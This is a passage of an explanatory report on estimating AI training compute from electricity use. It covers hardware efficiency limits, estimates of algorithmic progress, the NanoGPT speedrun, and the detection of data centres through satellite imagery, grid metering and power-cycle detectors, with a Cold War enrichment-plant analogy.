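At any of these rates, a training run at the EU's threshold would need less than a third as much power on chips five years newer. If an inspector misjudged the chips' age by two years, the estimate of operations would be off by a factor of 1.6 at 26% a year and 2 at 40%. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability, so the power needed falls even faster.

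Even so, the power draw of the largest training runs has kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the added power went to running more chips. The draw per GPU rose only a few percent a year, according to Epoch AI.

### Physical limits

Efficiency cannot keep doubling forever. The work computers did per joule doubled every 1.6 years between 1950 and 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law. EPRI reports that it has doubled only every 2.6 years since then. Ho and colleagues estimated the upper limit on arithmetic per joule for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors.

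They started from Landauer's principle, a result in physics which implies that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. At room temperature the minimum is a few zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10^-21 joules). A transistor that worked so close to the minimum would make frequent errors, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times as much. Chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors. The energy per operation is then

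(energy per switch × transistors switched) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues estimated a range for each quantity in the best chip engineers might ever build, assuming 4-bit numbers and at least one wire charged for each transistor that switches.

| Quantity | Most optimistic | Least optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
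| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 farads per metre | 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The number of transistors is so uncertain because a chip contains much more than multipliers. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve FP16, that is still about ten times as many as the multipliers need. Leakage current turned out to be negligible in most cases, mainly because newer transistor designs leak far less.

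The researchers repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined them. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. Without adjusting for number format, a 4-bit chip at the limit would perform more than 3,000 times as many operations per joule as an H100 does in FP16.

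EPRI summarises the range as 50 to 1,000 times current efficiency. The table shows when chips would reach each limit if they improved at a constant rate from the H100's release in late 2022.

| Limit, relative to the H100 | At 26% a year | At 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 2039 | 2034 |
| 200 times | 2045 | 2038 |
| 1,000 times | 2052 | 2043 |

EPRI concludes that the limits will not be reached before about 2035, though gains could slow well before then. Voltage is one likely obstacle. Current processors run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering this to 0.1 volts would cut the energy for charging wires 49-fold, but some researchers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, a level that would cut the energy only about twofold. Wires are another obstacle, because their capacitance per metre has not improved in 15 years. Transistors are also shrinking slowly. In an industry roadmap that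 Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

Improvements outside the chips' design could together raise the work done per joule about sixfold, and no real site could achieve all of that. In EPRI's figures, eliminating all the power that servers use outside the chips would improve efficiency by at most a factor of 2, and raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would add another factor of 2.5. The large cloud companies could cut site power by at most about 20% by eliminating cooling and other overhead.

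Ho and colleagues assume that a chip loses the energy stored in its transistors and wires as heat each time they switch. Reversible computing would recover some of that energy and could exceed their limit, but engineers would have to redesign chips substantially. The estimate also excludes analogue circuits, optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory.

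## How better algorithms change what a joule of training buys

The chip and the number format determine how many operations a joule can power. The capability those operations produce depends on the training method, which includes the model's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters and the choice of training text. A better method increases the capability gained per operation but not the number of operations per joule.

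If training methods have become three times as efficient since legislators set a threshold of 10^25 operations, a run of 3.3 × 10^24 operations now produces the kind of model they meant to cover. An inspector who correctly estimates that run's operations will still find it under the threshold.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a score and tracking how much training compute the best available method needs to reach it. Using this approach, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

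*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs compute C ÷ f(C) to reach the score an old method reaches with compute C, the gain is f(C). With a gain of 4, a run of 2.5 × 10^24 operations using the new method matches a run of 10^25 using the old one. The gain can depend on C, so an improvement may help large runs more than small ones.

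*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analysed hundreds of past models and is the starting point for much of the later debate about language models. Gundlach and colleagues report that it estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 and a growth rate of 2.83-fold a year, although 22,000-fold spread evenly over eleven years is closer to 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the total may be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency rose together and cannot be cleanly separated statistically. A 2,200-fold gain would be about 2-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, taken from a 2024 study.

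### A newer estimate of sixfold a year

Most tests of AI models become too easy within a few years, which makes a fixed score hard to follow for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. They then related capability to training compute F:

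capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a method and differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

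The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year overall, so better methods supplied a little over half of that gain. Most of the rest came from larger runs, since compute that grows 4.2-fold a year adds 0.168 × ln 4.2, or 0.24 units.

The sixfold figure is fragile because k is in the exponent and each Llama generation had only four models. The first generation implies a 5-fold yearly gain, Llama 2 implies 4-fold and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. Using the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models raised their central estimate to 9-fold.

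### Gains that appear only at large scale

To find the source of the gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) or the way the network encodes word order. Most changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time), gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The total stayed below 100-fold even with published estimates added for better data and other improvements they had not tested.

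Scale explains most of the difference between that total and 22,000. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023, and got a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early transformers. Better balancing model size against the amount of text multiplied that gain by 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale multiplied it by another 2.6, for a total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

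This result rests on a long extrapolation, because the largest network tested had 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which would shrink the gain. But if the pattern holds, better methods have helped small developers much less than large ones. For runs of 10^16 operations, the researchers estimate that methods improved about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware.

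The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token. If developers train ever larger ones, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A high rate measured against an old baseline therefore does not guarantee further gains over current methods.

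### One server, 45 minutes, then seven seconds

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, shows the effect of better methods on fixed hardware. The rules, given in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), require contestants to train a language model on one server with eight H100s until its loss on unseen web text is 3.28 or lower. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and at 3.28 the model gives the correct token a probability of about 4% on (geometric) average. Because the server stays the same, a shorter run uses proportionally less energy.

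The table assumes the 7.8 kW per server that the heaviest workloads averaged in the measurements of Newkirk and colleagues.

| Date of record | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2024 | 45 minutes | 5.9 kWh |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 3.2 kWh |
| November 8, 2024 | 7.8 minutes | 1.0 kWh |
| February 1, 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 0.39 kWh |
| Last record before October 28, 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 0.086 kWh |
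| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 0.015 kWh |

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) set the latest record, which is 403 times as fast as the first. The energy for one run fell from what a 10-watt bulb uses in 24 days to what it uses in an hour and a half.

For the early records, a rough count of operations separates the two links. The first run trained a model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, it needed 7.4 × 10^18 operations, which is 35% of what the server could do in 45 minutes at its FP16 peak, and about 350 billion operations per joule. Both figures happen to match the assumptions for the 100 MW site. By February 2025 the contestants needed only 0.73 billion tokens. The same rule gives 5.4 × 10^17 operations and a utilisation of 38%, although it is less exact here because they had also changed the model. Time fell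 15-fold, mostly because the amount of text fell nearly 14-fold, while operations per joule hardly changed.

Some records did come from using the chips more efficiently. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reports that the first nine improvements made the run 5.8 times as fast. Changes to parallel processing, the software framework and the number format contributed a factor of 1.3, and changes to the model and its optimizer contributed a factor of 4.3. Later contestants moved more of the arithmetic to FP8 and rewrote low-level GPU code. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting such code. An inspector would have to account for these gains in chip efficiency when converting joules to operations.

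For the latest record, Brunborg used the server's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a 37-billion-token text collection. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Even at their FP8 peak, the GPUs could have performed only about 1.1 × 10^17 operations in the 6.7 seconds, so they needed at least 70 times fewer than in the first run. The busier CPUs add little to the energy. At the 8.43 kW that Latif and colleagues measured with both GPUs and CPUs under stress, the run would use 0.016 kWh.

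The hints also show a weakness of measuring progress by a fixed score. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear one to five times in the table's source, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4–4.6, while the record model has a loss of 0.03–0.19 because it can look up the continuation. Brunborg attributes most of the gain to ordinary short phrases, but a lookup table that improves a model's predictions may not improve its performance on other tasks as much.

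The timing excludes preparation. In early 2025, Jordan warned that compiling the code took around five minutes the first time. Even if the server drew only its idle power of 1.86 kW, compiling would use 0.16 kWh, ten times as much as a 6.7-second run.

### How far the speedrun carries over to large models

The speedrun's time fell about 12-fold a year, or 5.7-fold a year without the latest record. Both rates are higher than most estimates for large models, and there are good reasons not to apply them to those models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion. It adds that the records leave out the compute used on ideas that failed.

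Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, and offers a partial test. The speedrun's methods of October 18, 2024 were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting point. Scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, the same methods matched the corresponding GPT-2 model on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier replication, a 2.5-fold saving. Much of the gain, but not all, therefore survived a 12-fold increase in model size. *Aster* reports that the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, trained it with the Muon optimizer, which emerged from the speedrun.

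Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's original training run for the full GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. In early 2026, Karpathy could beat its score for about $73 by running eight H100s for three hours. Better methods, better hardware and lower prices together cut the cost 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Chip-hours fell about 220-fold, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3.

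### Combining better chips with better methods

If hardware does h times as much work per joule each year and methods need a times fewer operations, the power required for a fixed capability after t years, in a run of the same length, is

power = original power ÷ (h × a)^t

If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, the combined gain is 4.2-fold a year, so a capability that needed 100 MW needs 100 ÷ 4.2², or about 5.7 MW, two years later. The table uses the published estimates in place of the threefold gain, with two of the hardware rates from the previous section, 26% a year for a broad set of GPUs and 40% for leading AI chips.

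| Yearly gain from methods | Basis | Power after two years, hardware +26% | Power after two years, hardware +40% | Time until 10 MW is enough, hardware +40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | Bottom of the range in Ho, Denain and colleagues | 63 MW | 51 MW | 6.8 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 14 MW | 12 MW | 2.1 years |
| 2.83 | 2024 estimate | 7.9 MW | 6.4 MW | 1.7 years |
| 6 | Central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.7 MW | 1.4 MW | 1.1 years |
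| 9 | The same researchers, for the models with the best methods | 0.8 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.9 years |

Uncertainty about methods affects the two-year result far more than uncertainty about chips. Raising the annual hardware gain from 26% to 40% changes the result by a factor of 1.2, while raising the annual methods gain from 2.1x to 6x changes it by a factor of 8. The rates in the middle of the table are also past averages. The future gain from methods could be well below 2.1x a year if developers find no successor to the transformer that helps as much at large scale.

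The calculation treats the two rates as independent, but they may not be. Some of the hardware gain comes from shorter number formats, which may raise the number of operations needed. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that if the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large runs, a shortage of electricity or a legal cap on compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

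### Leaders grow while followers catch up

Better algorithms have not lowered the power draw of the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, drew 19 MW, and that training Grok 3, released less than two years later, drew 110 MW. Grok 3 took almost 6 times the power and about 17 times the operations. EPRI reports that xAI's cluster in Memphis accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

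In August 2025, EPRI put the largest runs at 100–150 MW and forecast 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 by 2030. The forecast divides the growth in operations by the gains in hardware and run length. Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, hardware efficiency 33–52% and run length 10–20%:

slowest power growth: 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3-fold a year

fastest power growth: 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9-fold a year

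Both results exceed the 2.2-fold figure for 2018–2025. Training runs had been getting 25–50% longer each year, which held down peak power, but they now last more than 100 days and developers have less room to extend them.

Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in this calculation. Developers decide how many operations to perform, and the leading ones have used better methods to train more capable models instead of cheaper ones. EPRI notes that this could change if capability stopped improving with scale, because better methods would then bring developers to the plateau sooner, but it found little evidence of a plateau.

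Better methods help developers with less power reach capabilities the leaders already had. EPRI cites DeepSeek, which trained its models with around 10% of the compute of similarly capable American models. With hardware improving 1.4-fold and methods 3-fold a year, a developer who stays at 10 MW matches a 100 MW run after about 1.6 years. By then, a leader whose power grows 2.2-fold a year would have gone from 100 MW to about 350 MW, so the smaller developer would be further behind in power.

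If Gundlach and colleagues are right that new methods help large runs most, the gains may be uneven. A lab that repeats a large run from two years earlier would still benefit, but a university group working at a much smaller scale would gain less than the headline rates imply.

Whether the same trends call for raising or lowering a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models of the day has to rise as the leaders' training runs grow, as Erben and colleagues recommend for the EU's, while one meant to catch any model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as algorithms improve. For an ability that first required 10^25 operations, the threshold would have to drop to 2.3 × 10^24 after two years if algorithmic efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, or to 2.8 × 10^23 if it grew 6-fold a year.

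Koopmanschap and Barten examine how a falling threshold affects enforcement, and call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Monitoring known sites should keep working because inspectors watch each chip individually, although the cost rises as more actors become able to break the agreement. Tracking new chips should also work while only a few companies can make them. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, since smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and leave fewer traces in sales records, permits and staffing.

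### Compute spent somewhere else

A developer can also benefit from operations that took place earlier or in another company's data center, most simply by training an existing model further. Google trained the language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24 operations at an estimated 2.0 MW. Epoch AI lists the same total for Flan-PaLM, a version trained further to follow instructions, but a power draw of only 0.17 MW for that final stage. An inspector who saw only the final stage would have no sign of the earlier operations.

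In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's training run can be small because it builds on the larger run that produced the stronger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because compute from distillation, or from generating large amounts of synthetic text, can distort the relation between a model's final training run and its capability. Including these models could make gains from the stronger model's compute look like gains from better methods. Under a power-based rule, a site that trains a distilled model looks less significant than the model itself.

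Reinforcement learning moves compute to a different stage of training. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as 10 times more compute in the main phase of training. In the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The pace of improvement roughly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the change began around April 2024, months before reasoning models became common.

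Reasoning models get part of this gain by using more computation per answer. Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model with 10^25 operations and it performs like a conventional model trained with 10^26. At 350 billion operations per joule, the developer saves about 71 GWh of training energy. If each answer then takes one extra watt-hour, the extra energy use equals the saving after about 71 billion answers.

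## What electricity meters and satellite images can reveal about a site

The calculations so far assume that the inspector knows where a site is and that it spends all its time training one model. In practice, an inspector would have to establish both first. Satellite images and electricity meters are good for locating large computing sites, but they reveal less about what the computers are doing. A meter that takes readings quickly enough may still detect the regular swings in power draw that large training runs cause.

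### Estimating a site's power from its cooling

Epoch AI finds AI data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media and its own searches of satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, found buildings on freshly cleared land and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

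Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The cooling equipment, which usually stands around the building or on its roof, also indicates how much power the site can use, because it has to carry away the heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The power available to the computing equipment, or IT power, is then

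IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling must also remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, so this flow corresponds to about 212 MW.

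Few sites allow such a direct check. When Epoch AI compared the model with other estimates, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is about as much uncertainty as PUE added to the estimate for the 100 MW site, and much less than the factor of 3 from utilisation. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers first put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

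Air quality permits are a second source. US data centers normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and their capacity. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak load, but the largest AI sites increasingly install far fewer. Permits also describe plans, which can change, so they may not match what satellite images show has been built.

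Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 is second with 946 MW. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW, close to the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin would overtake all three if it reaches its planned 2,263 MW in 2028. The site figures are capacities, so actual draw may be lower.

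### How much of the world's AI computing has a known location

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had used earlier Epoch AI data to put the share at 15% of 20.2 million AI chips. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first measures computing capacity and the second counts chips, but coverage has clearly grown.

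The capacity missing from Epoch AI's data is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States, on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and on those that will reach roughly 100 MW. It also cannot apply its cooling model to Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do, although they may not reveal where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

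### Why detection weakens below 10 MW

Smaller sites are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Capacity | Power draw | Typical cooling | Other buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of US commercial buildings above about 18,500 m² have cooling towers, against 3% of smaller ones |
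| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a small building, on which cooling towers would look out of place. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive exterior.

The detection limit of about 10 MW rests largely on one test. Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a program that labels satellite images, recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single study can show that detection works at 10 MW, but not that it fails at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods.

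Sites below the detection limit can still do a lot of training. At 40% of the H100's peak FP8 speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 15 days. A site with 1,000 would need about five months. Parshall calculates, however, that a run of 10^27 operations would take roughly 20,000 H100s two years, at an average draw of 32 MW including cooling, which is well within the range that satellites can detect.

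### Finding small loads on the grid

Electricity records can reveal smaller sites than images can, at least within a country whose utilities cooperate. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which the MIRI draft treaty would start to require registration. Sixteen chips and their share of the servers draw about 16 kW, or about 26 kW with the 60% Parshall adds for cooling. That is as much as about twenty US homes, which average 1.2 kW each. The cluster would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that typically serves a group of houses, so it is very unlikely to be at a residential address.

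Among businesses, 26 kW is unremarkable. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. The shape of the load is more distinctive, because most businesses close at night and computers training a model do not. Engineers describe the shape by the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A typical business has a load factor (average power divided by peak power) of about 0.5, while a cluster that runs around the clock has one close to 1. Among 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If that share held for the roughly 492,000 US commercial buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. The national building model that supplied the 492,000 figure has only about eight buildings above 0.9. The buildings in both sets draw at least twice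 as much power as a 16-chip cluster, so these figures are only a guide to how many smaller buildings would stand out.

Utilities can also look for hidden loads on the feeder lines that run from substations to neighbourhoods. A feeder carries about 6 MW over three wires, so a 26 kW cluster adds only about 1% to the load on one wire at peak. At one meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW during the day, enough to mask the cluster switching on. At night, the cluster's 26 kW jump was seven to eight times the usual noise.

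Subtracting known loads makes unmetered ones easier to find. The power entering a branch of the grid must equal the power its customers use plus small losses, so any unexplained difference points to a load that no meter has recorded. Using measurements from the California Institute of Technology campus, Parshall found that this method cut the noise to 3.6–5.3 kW, so that a 26 kW step stood out even in the daytime.

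BC Hydro, the electric utility in British Columbia, Canada, compared readings from feeders and customer meters at about 9,000 points to estimate where cannabis growers were stealing electricity. The growers were taking about 850 GWh a year in the early 2010s, and the company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of about 4,000 sites drew 20 to 40 kW, similar to a 16-chip cluster.

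Such searches raise privacy questions. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose power draw averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what the cluster draws, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. The method also needs trustworthy data, so it works better for a government searching its own territory than for one checking a rival state. A government can collect satellite images without the rival's cooperation.

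### Why training makes power rise and fall

Satellite images can sometimes show that a site is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* concludes that a building in Virginia is operating, because its moving cooling fans left coloured streaks in an image. A thermal satellite image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, shows active cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). The owner is a bitcoin-mining company. Heat shows that computers are running, but not whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or mining bitcoin.

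The timing of the power draw provides more information. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work on the same step at once. Each chip processes its share of the text, which takes a lot of power, and then they all exchange results before the next step, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as lasting about a second, with calculation taking up 55–80% of it and power falling by roughly 30% during the exchange.

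Because the chips work in step, their power swings add up, so 10,000 chips produce a swing 10,000 times that of one chip. If the chips varied independently, most of the swings would cancel out, and the total would be only about 100 times that of one chip, the square root of 10,000. At the 100 MW site, where 77 MW reach the computers, a 30% drop would cut the load by up to 23 MW and restore it every second. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

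Answering users' questions produces no such regular pattern in power draw. Requests arrive at random and vary in length, and the software adds requests to the group it is processing and removes them at every step, so power fluctuates at many frequencies at once.

### A detector for the one-second cycle

Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for this rhythm. It has to cope with a rhythm that drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network can slow a run for anything from seconds to hours. The detector divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical level in that range. It then searches for the strongest path through the frames that changes frequency only gradually:

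score = average over frames of (strength at the chosen frequency − steps moved since the previous frame)

A drifting training run keeps a high score because the path can follow it, while random fluctuations score low because no slowly changing path stays on their peaks for long. Researchers developed this kind of tracking for sonar and also use it to search for gravitational waves.

The team set the threshold so that 1% of simulated five-minute recordings from a site answering users' questions would trigger a false alarm. The detector caught every undisguised training run unless the rhythm drifted a great deal, and even then it caught at least 96%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% with moderate drift.

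A 1% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no large training run would trigger about three false alarms daily. The researchers therefore combined the scores over time and raised an alarm only when the accumulated evidence was strong. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, the detection rate fell to 32%, because each reading covered a whole cycle and the highs and lows cancelled out. The smart meters on most US commercial buildings record only every 15 minutes or every hour. They can show a constant load but not these cycles, so an inspector would need to install a faster meter.

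### Simulated data and other loads with a rhythm

All these results come from simulated power traces. The model of a site's power draw during training uses published measurements of real data centers, but Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of a site answering questions and have not checked it against real power readings. If power draw at real sites fluctuates differently, the false-alarm rate could be higher. The team plans to test the detector on real groups of chips.

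Measurements taken closer to the chips have distinguished training from other work on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study that did this with 97% accuracy using a probe around a chip's power cables, and another that reached 98% using the chip's own sensors. However, the probe took millions of readings a second, and the operator controls the chip's sensors.

Even a perfect version of the detector would only identify a regular cycle, and other loads can produce one too. Programs unrelated to AI, servers processing users' prompts in bulk, and large batches of tests on a finished model may all repeat the same calculation about once a second. On a single Nvidia A100, the chip's own power control caused an oscillation at 0.31–0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. This oscillation should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips do not act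 in step. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known oscillations for each facility, as astronomers do for gravitational-wave detectors.

Some sites may also have permission for small training runs. The detector would find those too but wouldn't show their size, and the energy used sets only a loose limit on the number of operations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to the operator's code would help inspectors tell jobs apart, because they could collect readings from jobs they had identified. Those readings would also help set the threshold for Kimpson and colleagues' detector. Concealment would make both sites and training runs harder to detect, although Kimpson and colleagues found that hiding a run from their detector usually requires a lot of extra computation.

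### The Soviet enrichment plants

US intelligence analysts faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they tried to estimate how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was producing. Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers to separate the lighter isotope, uranium-235. This takes enormous amounts of electricity, and a plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article by Lowenhaupt that the CIA later declassified, describes how the agency estimated that power.

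In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had controlled Boston's electricity supply, found a photograph of the Urals power grid's control room in a Soviet magazine. The censor had covered the names and meters on the wall diagram. Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the layout of its transmission lines and worked outwards from there, using more than 100 Soviet publications, reports from returning prisoners of war and photographs from high-altitude balloons. In April 1959 he estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. Based on photographs a U-2 spy plane took of the site that July, his figure was about 10% too high.

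The CIA's economic analysts were working on the same question. They estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted their estimate of what ordinary industry used, and attributed the rest to the atomic plants. Parshall's method of looking for unexplained differences on a feeder uses the same logic on a much smaller scale.

Estimating uranium output from power proved harder than estimating the power itself. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that by 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the diffusion plants but remained very uncertain about their efficiency, and therefore their output. It also missed the Soviet adoption of centrifuges. The Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957, at the same site whose power supply Reeves had estimated, and was running a full industrial plant there by 1964.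 A US estimate that year judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely.

Centrifuges separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at high speed and need far less electricity. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort needed to separate a given amount of material to a given degree.

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Power for 7.5 million SWU a year |
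|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400–2,500 kWh | about 2,100 MW |
| Centrifuge | 50–60 kWh | about 47 MW |

The last column uses the capacity that World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives for Georges Besse II, the French centrifuge plant that replaced a diffusion plant. An analyst who mistook a centrifuge plant for a diffusion plant would underestimate its output by a factor of about 45. By comparison, an inspector who assumed H100s and FP16 at a site with Blackwell chips and FP8 would be wrong by a factor of about four.

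AI chips improve more gradually. At 40% a year, a 45-fold gain in efficiency would take about 11 years. Their efficiency is also easier for an inspector to find out than the efficiency of Soviet centrifuges was for the CIA, because Nvidia sells its chips commercially and publishes their specifications, while the Soviet Union kept its centrifuges secret for decades.

Estimating AI training from electricity use is in some respects harder than estimating uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant makes one kind of product, so analysts who had identified a plant knew what its electricity was for. An AI data center can switch from training to answering questions without any change to the building. A unit of separative work also enriches the same amount of uranium in any year, while training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

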